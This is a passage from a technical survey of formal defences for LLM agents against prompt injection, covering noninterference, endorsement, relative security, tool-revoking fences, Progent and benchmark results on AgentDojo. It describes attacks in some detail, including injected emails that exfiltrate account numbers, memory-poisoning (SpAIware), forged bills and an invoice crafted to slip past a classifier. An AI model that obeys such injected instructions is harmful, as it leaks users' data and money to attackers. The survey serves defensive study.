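*Probabilistic* means the theorem compares how likely each result is, so it catches the assistant that proposes Tuesday nine times in ten if the round has closed and one time in ten if it hasn't.

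A *termination-insensitive* theorem allows runs to differ in whether they finish. A run may fail to finish because it loops forever or a check stops it.

To combine these ideas, let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees result q for two inputs that look the same. They may add up to less than 1, and the rest is the probability that the run doesn't finish. The theorem requires that some ω exists with:

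μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

To test this, one can take the larger probability for each result and add them up. For the assistant above, this gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so no ω exists. The following assistant passes:

| | Tuesday | Thursday | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round closed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Round still open | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The larger probabilities add up to exactly 1. If the unfinished runs had finished in the right way, both rows would be 0.5 and 0.5, so those runs could account for the whole difference.

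If a program always finishes, the two rows must be identical. In general, the statistical distance between the rows, which is half the sum of the differences between their results, is at most the average probability of not finishing. Both quantities are 0.15 here, so this assistant leaks as much as the theorem allows.

The proof constructs ω by running a modified version of the program. As soon as a computation's label becomes too high for the observer, the modified version skips it and puts a dummy value in its place. Skipping removes ways to get stuck, so each visible result is at least as likely as before. The modified version never uses hidden data, so both inputs give the same probabilities. Those probabilities add up to at most 1, so they meet all the conditions on ω.

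The theorem holds even if the model's replies are wrong or malicious, as long as their probabilities depend only on the current conversation. A model service that remembered a secret from one conversation and used it in another would violate this condition.

### Relaxing a label on purpose

An agent often has to act on something it read. Garby and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sorts an email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. Because the category comes from untrusted text, `send_email` would reject it unless it is first marked as trusted, which LLMbda's `endorse` operation does. With four possible categories, an attacker can influence the subject by at most two bits.

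The program must ensure that the value is one of the four, because `endorse` itself accepts any text. FIDES can allow similar exceptions through its policies. In LLMbda, a reviewer can find every exception by searching the program for `endorse`.

The second theorem, insulated noninterference, shows that these exceptions don't weaken the protection of secrets. However a program uses `endorse`, and whatever untrusted input the attacker chooses, secrets don't affect public results, though they may affect whether the run finishes. This rules out a faulty `endorse` that removes the secrecy label along with the untrusted one. The same proof, with secrecy and trust swapped, shows that a program that relaxes secrecy keeps its protection against untrusted input.

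The theorem doesn't protect whatever the endorsed value controls. If Michelle asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, the plan has to endorse the account number in that file. An attacker who replaces the file then receives the money, because a forged bill in the same place gets the same label as a genuine one.

An attacker might also try to make the model write code that contains `endorse`. Such code runs in an untrusted context, where `endorse` has no effect because it cannot make a value more trusted than its context. This protection fails if another `endorse` marked the attacker's text as trusted before the model turned it into code.

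### The program that calls the model

Proofs about software often apply to a simplified description of the program, so someone has to argue separately that the real program matches it. For example, *PerMIT* (2026) proves properties of an agent's memory in Lean, but no machine checks that the Lean model matches the rules in the paper.

Garby and colleagues wrote their interpreter in Lean and proved the theorems about that same interpreter. It runs the agent's program, keeps the labels and calls the model. The proofs represent the model as an unknown function from conversations to replies. When the agent runs, Lean replaces this function with a request over the network. A third theorem states that if the replies follow the model's probabilities, the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability given by the rules of the calculus. A bug like the one in CaMeL's interpreter would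 have made the proof fail.

The network code and Lean itself remain in the trusted base. So does anything that connects the agent to real tools, because the calculus assumes that all data sources are part of the program. In the researchers' tests, Python code copied a simulated bank account into the program and copied the changes back. A developer who connects LLMbda to a live mail server needs similar code and must label the incoming mail correctly.

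### What the theorems still allow

An attacker who can see whether a run finished may learn something from each run, which is serious if the attacker can repeat runs. CaMeL retries failed plans in an ordinary Python loop outside its interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. Garby and colleagues point out that each attempt can reveal one bit, namely whether the policy blocked it. A program could find any whole amount up to a million in twenty attempts by testing whether it is above 500,000, then halving the remaining range each time.

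The paper's agent, Randori, runs its retry loop inside the calculus. It tests its program on invented data until the program works, then writes a final version for the real data. This prevents a failed attempt on real data from influencing the next one, although someone could still restart the whole agent and watch whether it finishes.

An agent can leak data even through requests that its policy blocks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* examines an agent with CaMeL-style tags whose policy blocks every attempt to send private notes. An attacker who sees the arguments of the blocked requests can still learn about the notes, although seeing only which tool the agent tried to call is harmless in that example. A shared error log that records the arguments could therefore undo the protection. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove also does not cover the timing and size of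 network messages.

The theorems also don't guarantee that displayed text is true. Michelle's summary may repeat an attacker's lies, and an "untrusted" label beside it would only warn her. Willison describes a summary that tells the user to copy an encoded string into a website to see a funny picture of a monkey. The string contains the user's private data, so a user who follows the instruction sends that data to the attacker, even though the software has sent nothing.

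### Permission for each part of a call

Two designs from 2026 control the last step before a tool acts, and neither is claimed to guarantee noninterference for the model. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) starts from the observation that the parts of a tool call need different permissions. Suppose a programming agent reads the log of a failed software test, which an attacker may have altered. The log may legitimately show which file to repair, but it should not determine which tool the agent uses, mark the change as approved, or cause the agent to make the change twice.

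In this design, trusted code can check a file path from the log and approve it for one field of one tool call. The agent can also copy lines of the log into a comment, where they count as data without authority. If later software reads the comment and might act on it, the text becomes untrusted input again. Code, database commands and other content that can itself cause effects need permission for the exact effect. The whole call needs a single-use permission, so the log can't trigger a repeat. A gate ties all these permissions to one description of the action, so the agent can't use them for a different one.

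Compared with a label on each value, this adds control over whether and how often a call happens. It doesn't establish that the call is a good idea, because an agent with all the required permissions can still make the wrong repair to the right file.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses add-ons that change an agent's behaviour. It describes two mail add-ons with identical code, which sends whatever text the model provides. One add-on's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, while the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. Li and colleagues prove that if a reviewer's evidence looks the same for a safe add-on and a leaking one, a sound reviewer can't exempt either from later checks.

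PACE therefore checks every call just before it runs, when the actual arguments are known. It keeps a graph of recorded influences, much as FORGE does, and looks for paths from secrets or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. It then computes the lowest-weight set of links to cut, which often means blocking the call. A separate check compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request, which the model's text can't extend. PACE needs this second check because a path in the graph looks the same whether the user wanted the call or an attacker caused it.

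PACE's proofs apply to a strict version that keeps every cut. The version that Li and colleagues tested can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorises it, so it doesn't have the full guarantee. Even for the strict version, the guarantee covers only influences that appear in the graph. PACE also searches arguments for known secrets in several encodings, but it misses secrets that the model has paraphrased or translated.

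## What counts as a leak when the agent is meant to share data?

Suppose Michelle tells her assistant to answer every meeting request with the times she is free this week. When a stranger asks, the assistant violates noninterference by following Michelle's instruction, because its reply depends on her secret calendar. The label checks in FIDES would also block the reply, because the stranger isn't among the people allowed to read her calendar.

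Many ordinary programs have the same problem. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a program that publishes the average of secret salaries. Even a login page breaks noninterference, because anyone who types a wrong password learns that it is wrong.

### Release policies

The usual repair is declassification, which means releasing secret information on purpose under a written release policy. One way to write such a policy is as a function e that extracts the part of the secret that may come out. For Michelle, e turns a calendar into a list of free times. The assistant complies if, with everything else equal:

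for all calendars s and t with e(s) = e(t), obs(s) = obs(t)

A calendar agent may be allowed to tell strangers when its user is free, but not what the user is doing. A dentist's appointment and a board meeting at the same hour leave the same free times, so a stranger must get the same reply in both cases. More generally, if e(s) is the information the agent may share about private data s, then any two values of s with the same e(s) must produce the same reply. This condition is noninterference when e is constant, and it permits any disclosure of s when e(s) = s.

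Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A policy that restricts only one of these can still allow a leak through another. If a shop may log four digits of a card number at each purchase, an attacker who chooses which digits are logged can collect the whole number over several purchases. A policy that reveals only whether the secret equals a given guess also lets an attacker learn the secret after enough guesses.

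Robust declassification restricts who controls the release of data. It requires that an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, illustrate it with the statement `p := u * s`, in which s is secret and the attacker can read p and change u. If u starts at zero, an attacker who only watches sees zero whatever s is, but one who sets u to 1 reads s. The same condition rejects Michelle's assistant, because a stranger gets her free times by writing to her. For the assistant to pass, its designer has to endorse the test for meeting requests, which in effect declares that outsiders may trigger this release.

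### A new policy for every task

Michelle's policy for meeting requests is wrong for her other tasks. A summary of her mail should release nothing to outsiders, while a message to an investor may need to include revenue figures. A conventional app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can write the policy once. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that nobody knows the right policy for an agent until the user gives it a task. Having security experts write a policy for each task is impractical, so *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposes generating it automatically.

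Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, built such a system at Google. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, without seeing any untrusted content. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy makes the agent read the list of invoices first, then lets it pay only Acme and only an amount from the list. Across four models, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with these policies than without them. Some tasks failed because the model writing the policy had guessed wrongly about the data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed "London Luxury".

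Tiffany and colleagues also examined what an attacker in full control of the agent could do within each policy. The policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, but only 62–85% of those in Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks in which the attackers' goals require the same tools as the user's task.

Generated policies can also be too loose. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model translated written access rules directly into code. It got the prohibition wrong in 62.5% of the policies that should have contained one. It also omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that needed it, which gave unauthorized people access.

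### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

A release policy describes what the agent may reveal, but not what extra information an attacker gains from an attack. Obeying an injected instruction doesn't always make an agent insecure. If a stranger's email just says "send your free times" and the assistant obeys, the stranger learns nothing they couldn't have learned by asking for a meeting.

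Relative security makes this comparison precise. Dongol, Griffin and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Relative Security* for processor attacks such as Spectre. Modern processors guess which branch a program will take and start executing it early, and a wrong guess can leave traces of secret data in the processor's cache. Programs also reveal some data without any guessing, so guessing counts as a leak only if it reveals more than the program already does. In one of the paper's examples, a program looks up a secret whenever its input is below 2. On input 3, a wrong guess makes the processor look up the secret anyway. This is not a new leak, because the attacker could have got the same secret by entering 1.

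Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* applies the definition to agents in a framework called PlanTERS. As in Meijer's scheme, a planner writes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, and an interpreter runs it. The planner and interpreter are both trusted. The interpreter uses the model for steps such as writing a summary, and every tool call and untrusted read passes through a runtime monitor. The attacker writes the untrusted content and also chooses how the model reacts to it, including which texts it treats as instructions and when it follows them. In the basic version, each time the model follows one of these instructions, it makes one tool call that isn't in the plan.

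The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. For each run r, let Sec(r) be the secrets the agent reads, Act(r) the content the attacker supplies and Obs(r) what the attacker observes. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if:

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

In other words, the attacker did the same thing in both runs and saw different results, which distinguishes σ₁ from σ₂. The deployed agent is relatively secure if:

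for every two runs of the deployed agent that leak (σ₁, σ₂), some two runs of the reference agent leak (σ₁, σ₂)

Each reference run must start with the same memory and receive the same trusted inputs as the run it matches. The attacker's input must be the same in both reference runs, but it may differ from the input in the deployed agent's runs. So if an attacker can use an injection to distinguish two values of Michelle's data, some input must also distinguish them when the model never obeys injections. The plan serves as the release policy, so nobody has to write one.

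### Summaries, meetings and reset codes

Dongol tests the definition on small agents, adapted here to Michelle's case. In the first, the agent's plan is to look up her account number, read an email and show her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a web address containing the account number. If the model follows it, different account numbers produce different requests to the attacker's server. The reference agent never fetches anything, so this leak is new and the agent is insecure.

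The fenced version differs only in its monitor, which revokes the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it without any sign visible to the attacker. The attacker observes nothing from either agent, so the fenced summariser is relatively secure.

The assistant that answers meeting requests passes without a fence, although an email saying "send your calendar" makes it go beyond Michelle's instructions and send the calendar to someone who hasn't asked for a meeting. It passes because a genuine request makes the reference agent send the same calendar, so the two agents can reveal the same differences. If the assistant also has access to a password reset code from another task, and the email adds "also include the reset code", the assistant fails because no email makes the reference agent send the code. The earlier pass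 therefore covers only the injection "send your calendar".

A plan can also raise a fence itself by calling a lock, after which the monitor denies every further message. Its position matters:

| Version | Order of steps | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret and anything already in memory |
| Middle fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Anything already in memory |
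| Early fence | Lock before reading the email | Nothing |

In a processor, a fence can be placed just before the instruction that would leak data. An injection in an email adds a new leaking call, which the model may make at any time after reading the email, so the lock must be in place before the model reads it.

### Approving a tool or an exact message

An assistant can't reply to what it reads if it is barred from using that information in what it sends. Suppose the assistant repeatedly reads an email, gets Michelle's approval for a reply and sends the reply. Its memory also contains a private note, and its plan has no step that sends the note.

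If Michelle's approval covers the sending tool, it permits the next message, whatever it contains. Suppose Michelle approves her reply, but before the interpreter sends it, the model follows a request in an attacker's email and sends the private note. This uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Michelle's own reply.

If she approves the exact message instead, the monitor allows an injected message only if its text is identical to the approved reply. Suppose the reply is "Tuesday suits me". If the note says something else, the monitor blocks the injected message, and the reply goes out as planned. If the note says "Tuesday suits me", the injected message goes out and the monitor blocks the planned copy. The attacker receives the same single message in both cases, but one step earlier in the second.

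Whether this is a leak depends on what the attacker can observe. An attacker who sees only the content and order of messages learns nothing, so exact approval is relatively secure at what Dongol calls the event level. At the step level, where the attacker also sees timing, the early reply reveals that the note equals it. The reference agent always sends the reply at the planned step, so the assistant is not relatively secure at this level.

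The event-level definition also misses some differences that an ordinary recipient would notice, because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads. Suppose the monitor allows the agent to fetch one newsletter and nothing else, and an attacker injects an instruction to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor blocks the forbidden page, so the attacker sees a fetch only if the secret is 0. The event-level definition doesn't compare these two runs, so it misses this leak, which the step-level definition detects.

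### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

The fenced summariser is an instance of a general theorem. It states that an agent is relatively secure at the event level if its monitor revokes every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem holds for every plan, under these conditions:

- No later input gives any of the revoked tools back.
- Each injection is a single call to one of those tools.
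- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The content of an injected call may depend on secrets, but the decision to make it may not depend on secrets or on the monitor's earlier answers.
- The run finishes.

Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to follow. After it, the monitor denies every injected call, and a denied call changes neither the plan's data nor the monitor's state. The reference agent can wait during these calls, and the two agents otherwise take the same steps. Each run of the deployed agent therefore matches a reference run in which the attacker sees exactly the same messages. This is more than the definition requires, and it means that an injection can't change the number of messages either.

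The condition about giving tools back is easy to violate in a loop. In one example, each new report from the user allows the agent to send messages again while the previous email is still in the model's context. The model follows the instructions in that email and sends the new report to the attacker. Returning the tools only after a fresh session has cleared the context prevents this. For loops that never end, the theorem also requires that the model doesn't keep following injections forever, because the plan would then never continue. A step-level version also requires that the secrets don't affect which steps the plan takes.

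The theorem also assumes seven things about the software around the model:

1. A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change steps.
2. The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
3. Untrusted content enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
4. Denied requests have no effect the attacker can see.
5. The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Showing Michelle a summary must not load an image from the attacker's server, for example.
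6. A fresh session removes everything the model has retained from untrusted content.
7. The attacker can't write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is therefore not one.

If an injection can run a whole program instead of making one call, a fence may not be enough. The program could copy a secret into the variable holding the text of a planned reply, and the plan would then send the secret in that reply. Discarding everything the program writes prevents this, but the fence must also block the program's reads. Otherwise the program could open one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on the secret, and the server's records would show the attacker which one it opened.

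The theorem doesn't help with Michelle's meeting assistant. An injection in a meeting request could make the assistant call the sending tool, so the monitor would have to revoke that tool when the assistant reads the request, and the assistant then couldn't reply. Revoking tools this way suits tasks that only read and report. For tasks that involve answering strangers, the nearest general result covers approval of exact messages, which would require Michelle to approve every reply.

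### Verdicts on 25 agents

Dongol judged 25 small agents in this way. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on what the attacker can see or on how the model and its software behave. Many of the favourable verdicts cover only one or two injected emails. The agents serve as test cases for the definition and do not fully implement the defences they represent.

One of the six marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. If no two texts look the same after marking, the marking can be undone, so for any model that follows an instruction in plain text, there is another that follows the marked version. No marking scheme therefore protects an agent against the worst possible model. The agent is secure only if its model treats marked text as untrusted.

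Dongol also modelled attacks on real products. In one, a stranger posts an issue in a user's public GitHub repository, telling an agent to publish private data in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Revoking the pull-request tool when the agent first reads untrusted content stops this, but also blocks any pull request the user wanted. In another attack, called SpAIware, a web page plants an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that makes later conversations send the user's messages to the attacker. This breaks the sixth assumption, because the instruction outlasts the session. A fence works again if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted.

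The definitions, theorems and examples fill about 31,600 lines across 89 files for the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. They extend *Relative Security*, an earlier formalisation in the public Archive of Formal Proofs. Claude Code helped write the new proofs, and Isabelle checked all of them.

### How other definitions judge the same agents

Dongol compares relative security with older definitions on the meeting assistant, the version with the reset code, and an agent with CaMeL-style labels. The last agent's plan is to query a quarantined model about an email and Michelle's private notes, then send the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the answer. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, but the label check allows either message because both numbers are public.

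| Definition | Meeting assistant | With reset code | Sends 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Release policy written for the task | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Robust declassification | Rejected unless someone endorses the test | Rejected | Rejected unless someone endorses the test |
| Explicit secrecy (as in FIDES) | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
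| Relative security | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

Relative security counts the same releases as leaks here as a well-written release policy would, without anyone having to write the policy. But it also permits any release that the plan includes by mistake. If the plan is to send Michelle's whole calendar, including the names of the people she is meeting, the reference agent sends it too, so the definition doesn't count this as a leak.

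To limit what the plan itself reveals, someone has to state a bound, such as "free times only". If the reference agent respects the bound and the deployed agent is secure relative to the reference agent, the deployed agent respects the bound too. The bound is again a release policy, but whoever checks that the reference agent respects it can ignore injections.

### A monitor that denies everything, and a secret worth one bit

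A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, because neither the agent nor its reference agent can then send anything. But revoking only some permissions can change the verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection makes the agent fetch a web address containing the same secret. The agent passes because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the monitor revokes the sending tool, the reference agent reveals nothing, but the deployed agent still reveals the secret through the web address. It therefore fails, although the attacker learns no more than before.

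A more serious problem arises when the plan answers guesses. Suppose the secret is a four-digit code, and the plan reads one guess from a stranger and replies whether it is correct. An injection makes the deployed agent send the code itself. The reference agent can also distinguish any two codes, such as 1234 and 5678, if the stranger guesses one of them. Every leak of the deployed agent therefore has a match in the reference agent, so the deployed agent counts as relatively secure. But one run of the reference agent reveals only whether a single guess is right, and finding the code that way could take 9,999 runs. The permitted answer hides a much larger leak, a problem similar to what Sabelfeld and Sands call occlusion.

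The definition allows this because the reference agent's input may depend on which two secrets are being compared. Uniform relative security removes that freedom. It requires a single function α, chosen before the secrets, that turns the attacker's input to the deployed agent into an input for the reference agent:

if r₁ and r₂ leak (σ₁, σ₂), then two reference runs with attacker input α(Act(r₁)) leak (σ₁, σ₂)

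In the code example, α has to turn the injected email into the same guess, say 1234, whatever the code is. The deployed agent fails because it sends different codes when the secret is 5678 and when it is 9012, while the reference agent answers "no" both times. The meeting assistant still passes, because α can turn "send your calendar" into the same genuine meeting request whatever the calendar contains. The fence theorem also holds in the uniform version, because each run in the theorem matches a reference run with the same input.

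Kanniwadi and Myers fix the order of choices in a similar way. In their definitions, every attacker must have a weaker counterpart that reproduces the attacker's behaviour for every possible secret, so the choice of counterpart can't depend on the secret.

The uniform version still doesn't count questions within a single run. If one run of the plan answered 9,999 guesses, α could supply them all, and an injection that revealed the code immediately would pass.

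### What PlanTERS leaves out

PlanTERS covers only leaks. An agent can still be relatively secure if an injection makes it delete files or pay a fixed sum to the wrong person, because these actions may reveal nothing about Michelle's data. Kanniwadi and Myers' definitions also compare the system's trusted outputs, so they can express some integrity requirements.

Agents whose model chooses each call as it goes are also excluded, because they have no plan fixed before the first untrusted read and therefore no reference agent to compare them with. One example is the assistant from the first section, which decided to call `send_email` after reading the attacker's message.

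The framework also assumes that the attacker can't answer the agent's calls. A search engine run by the attacker would see the query, which might contain Michelle's data, and could choose its reply based on it. The framework doesn't cover systems of several agents, probabilistic guarantees, side channels beyond the modelled timing, or mistakes by the planner either.

Finally, the proofs don't cover a model whose decision to obey depends on a secret or on the monitor's refusals, though a real model can easily behave this way. A fence would still deny the model's injected calls. But the model might keep making them forever if the secret has one value and stop if it has another, so an attacker waiting for a planned message could learn something about the secret when the message doesn't arrive.

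## What do tests of these designs show, and what do they cost?

A proof about an agent holds for every email an attacker could send, but it covers only the policy that someone wrote, and it relies on the trusted base. Testing a proved design with a few hundred emails can still reveal a harmful action that the policy permits, a wrongly labelled data source or a bug in the code around the proved part. Tests also measure how useful the agent is, which the proofs don't cover.

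### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most published figures come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications in which agents carry out tasks while an attacker interferes. *AgentDojo* (2024) counts 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 cases and describes how they work. The four environments are an office workspace (email, calendar and files), a bank, a travel booking service, and the team chat service Slack. Each case pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar events to an outside server. The benchmark plants the attacker's text where a stranger's text might appear, for example in the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code inspects the simulated environment to check, for example, whether an email was sent or money was moved, so no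 language model has to judge the result.

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Usefulness is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Researchers measure usefulness both with and without attacks, and the usefulness figures below come from runs without attacks unless stated otherwise.

The usual injection is a fixed template, with the same wording whatever defence the agent has. In one banking case, a bill contains text that claims to be an important message from the user, Emma Johnson, and tells the assistant to send a payment to the attacker's account before doing anything else. The benchmark's creators called their attacks relatively simple.

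A low attack success rate doesn't always reflect a good defence. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would look nearly perfect. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *AgentDyn* that many newer models have seen this attack's template in training.

### What policy checks do to usefulness

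Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, their label-tracking agent, with GPT-4o and an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 of the attackers' goals, and FIDES with its policy checks on carried out none. AgentDojo's code counted slightly more successes, 160 and 3. Costa and colleagues discounted the extra ones by hand, some because the policy had blocked the call and others because the policy allowed the action, as with certain Slack messages. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though an attacker may still have achieved a goal through an action the policy allowed.

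The share of tasks completed, in per cent, was:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them. FIDES, which hides untrusted data in variables, completed 50%. Part of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

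The rest of the loss comes from tasks that the policy forbids. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment, as Costa and colleagues intended. In banking and Slack, over 40% of tasks require tool calls that depend on what the agent reads, compared with 10% or less in the other two environments.

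The same split helps to explain why the figures for CaMeL, which runs a plan under label checks, differ so much. Narisetty and colleagues cite its designers' test with OpenAI's o3, in which no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded and CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning. Other researchers found a larger loss. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks, it completed 67% with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5 with its policy checks off, but only 37.5% with either model with them on. Across five models tested by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL completed between 26% and 53% of tasks, while undefended agents completed between 63% and 90%. Those tests left out the workspace tasks, where checks reduce FIDES's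 usefulness the least, which probably makes CaMeL look worse.

Better models should reduce the losses from clumsy planning, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids. The identical 37.5% result for two different models suggests that the policy set the limit there. TypeGuard, a similar system written in Haskell, completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Garby and colleagues quote its designers as explaining that many tasks involve "flows that no secure policy would admit".

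### Two payments in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues also tested Randori, their LLMbda agent. They paired each of the 16 banking tasks with nine attacks and ran every pair three times on each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs. The agent resisted the attack in all but two. Without attacks, it completed between 65% and 75% of the tasks.

Both failures happened with GPT-5.2 on the same pair, an example of the forged bill described earlier. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with their own payment request. The plan has to `endorse` those contents, and the theorem for such plans protects only secrets, so it doesn't rule out the attacker's payment.

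Garby and colleagues also tested a version without `endorse` on the other two models. It stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with the other. CaMeL's designers had seen the same case in their own tests and excluded it from their threat model.

The test was also easier than the headline number suggests. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan before reading any mail is enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 pairs, or 423 runs, test the labels. Even a perfect score on those 47 pairs shows only, with 95% confidence, that the agent resists at least 92% of such attacks.

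Planning first can also fail. In one banking task, the agent has to follow a file's instructions precisely. With its checks off, CaMeL twice wrote a plan containing a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. An attacker who controlled the file's contents could therefore choose which tools the agent called, even without being able to add a step to the plan.

Randori's advantage over CaMeL in usefulness is hard to estimate because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and allows endorsement. The comparison also used only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points either way.

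### Progent: rules on single tool calls

Labels require software that follows data through the whole agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a runtime monitor that is easier to add to an existing agent and checks only the name and arguments of each tool call. A rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as "allow `send_slack_msg` when the recipient is alice". Progent checks the rules that forbid calls first, and it refuses any call that no rule allows.

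In an example from the Progent paper, a user asks the agent to do whatever is in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". A language model writes a first policy from this request, allowing only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting. Once the agent has learned the account name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, but no rule allows `send_email`, so Progent refuses the call.

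The model that proposes these changes reads tool results, which an attacker may have written. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, as Google's verifier does, to check whether the new policy allows anything the old one forbade. If it does, the change is an expansion and somebody has to approve it; otherwise Progent applies it. The agent's permissions never grow without approval, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permitted calls, such as a product description that leads a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

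On AgentDojo, attacks on agents running GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. This makes the low rates more impressive in one way, but they don't test the guarantee, which restricts nothing if every expansion is approved. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on a language model not being fooled by the tool results it reads. The objection is fair for this setting, but it doesn't apply if Progent denies all expansions. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when Progent kept its first policy unchanged, and never when a person reviewed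 the first policy and every expansion.

### An attacker who knows the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Narisetty and colleagues ran one on Progent, targeting the model that updates the policy because it is the part an attacker can reach with text. They wrote an injection that described the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, hoping the model would add it to the policy.

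The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote the policies. Narisetty and colleagues used the first eight user tasks in each of three environments and repeated the whole study three times. The average attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Environment | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
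| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The adapted attack did worse than the fixed one overall. Narisetty and colleagues think that the polite wording meant for the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker with both versions could use whichever worked better in each environment, which would give a mean of 4.8%. The zeros for the workspace are weak evidence of Progent's effect, since the agent ignored those injections even without a defence.

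Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one defence on a weak model, with a single handwritten template and few tasks. They also note that they didn't try an attack optimised with access to the model's weights, or one that achieves its goal using only permitted tools. They conclude that their result is consistent with deterministic enforcement being harder to attack, but doesn't establish it. Shi and colleagues' own earlier adaptive attacks, on GPT-4o, succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time.

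### How fixed tests misled the field

Filters and specially trained models had equally good results until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences and broke most of the twelve they tried. A fixed test measures the average success rate of the injections it contains, while an attacker looks for the injection most likely to work. A defence that recognises wording shared by the test's injections can bring that average down to zero without making the attacker's best injection any less likely to work.

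Ma and colleagues give an example with PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. PIGuard deletes almost all of the message from "Emma Johnson" in the bill, and the attack fails. The adapted attack looks like an ordinary invoice, with a small verification fee, a payee's account number and a notice that the payment destination has changed. No sentence looks like an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard lets the invoice through, and the agent pays the attacker.

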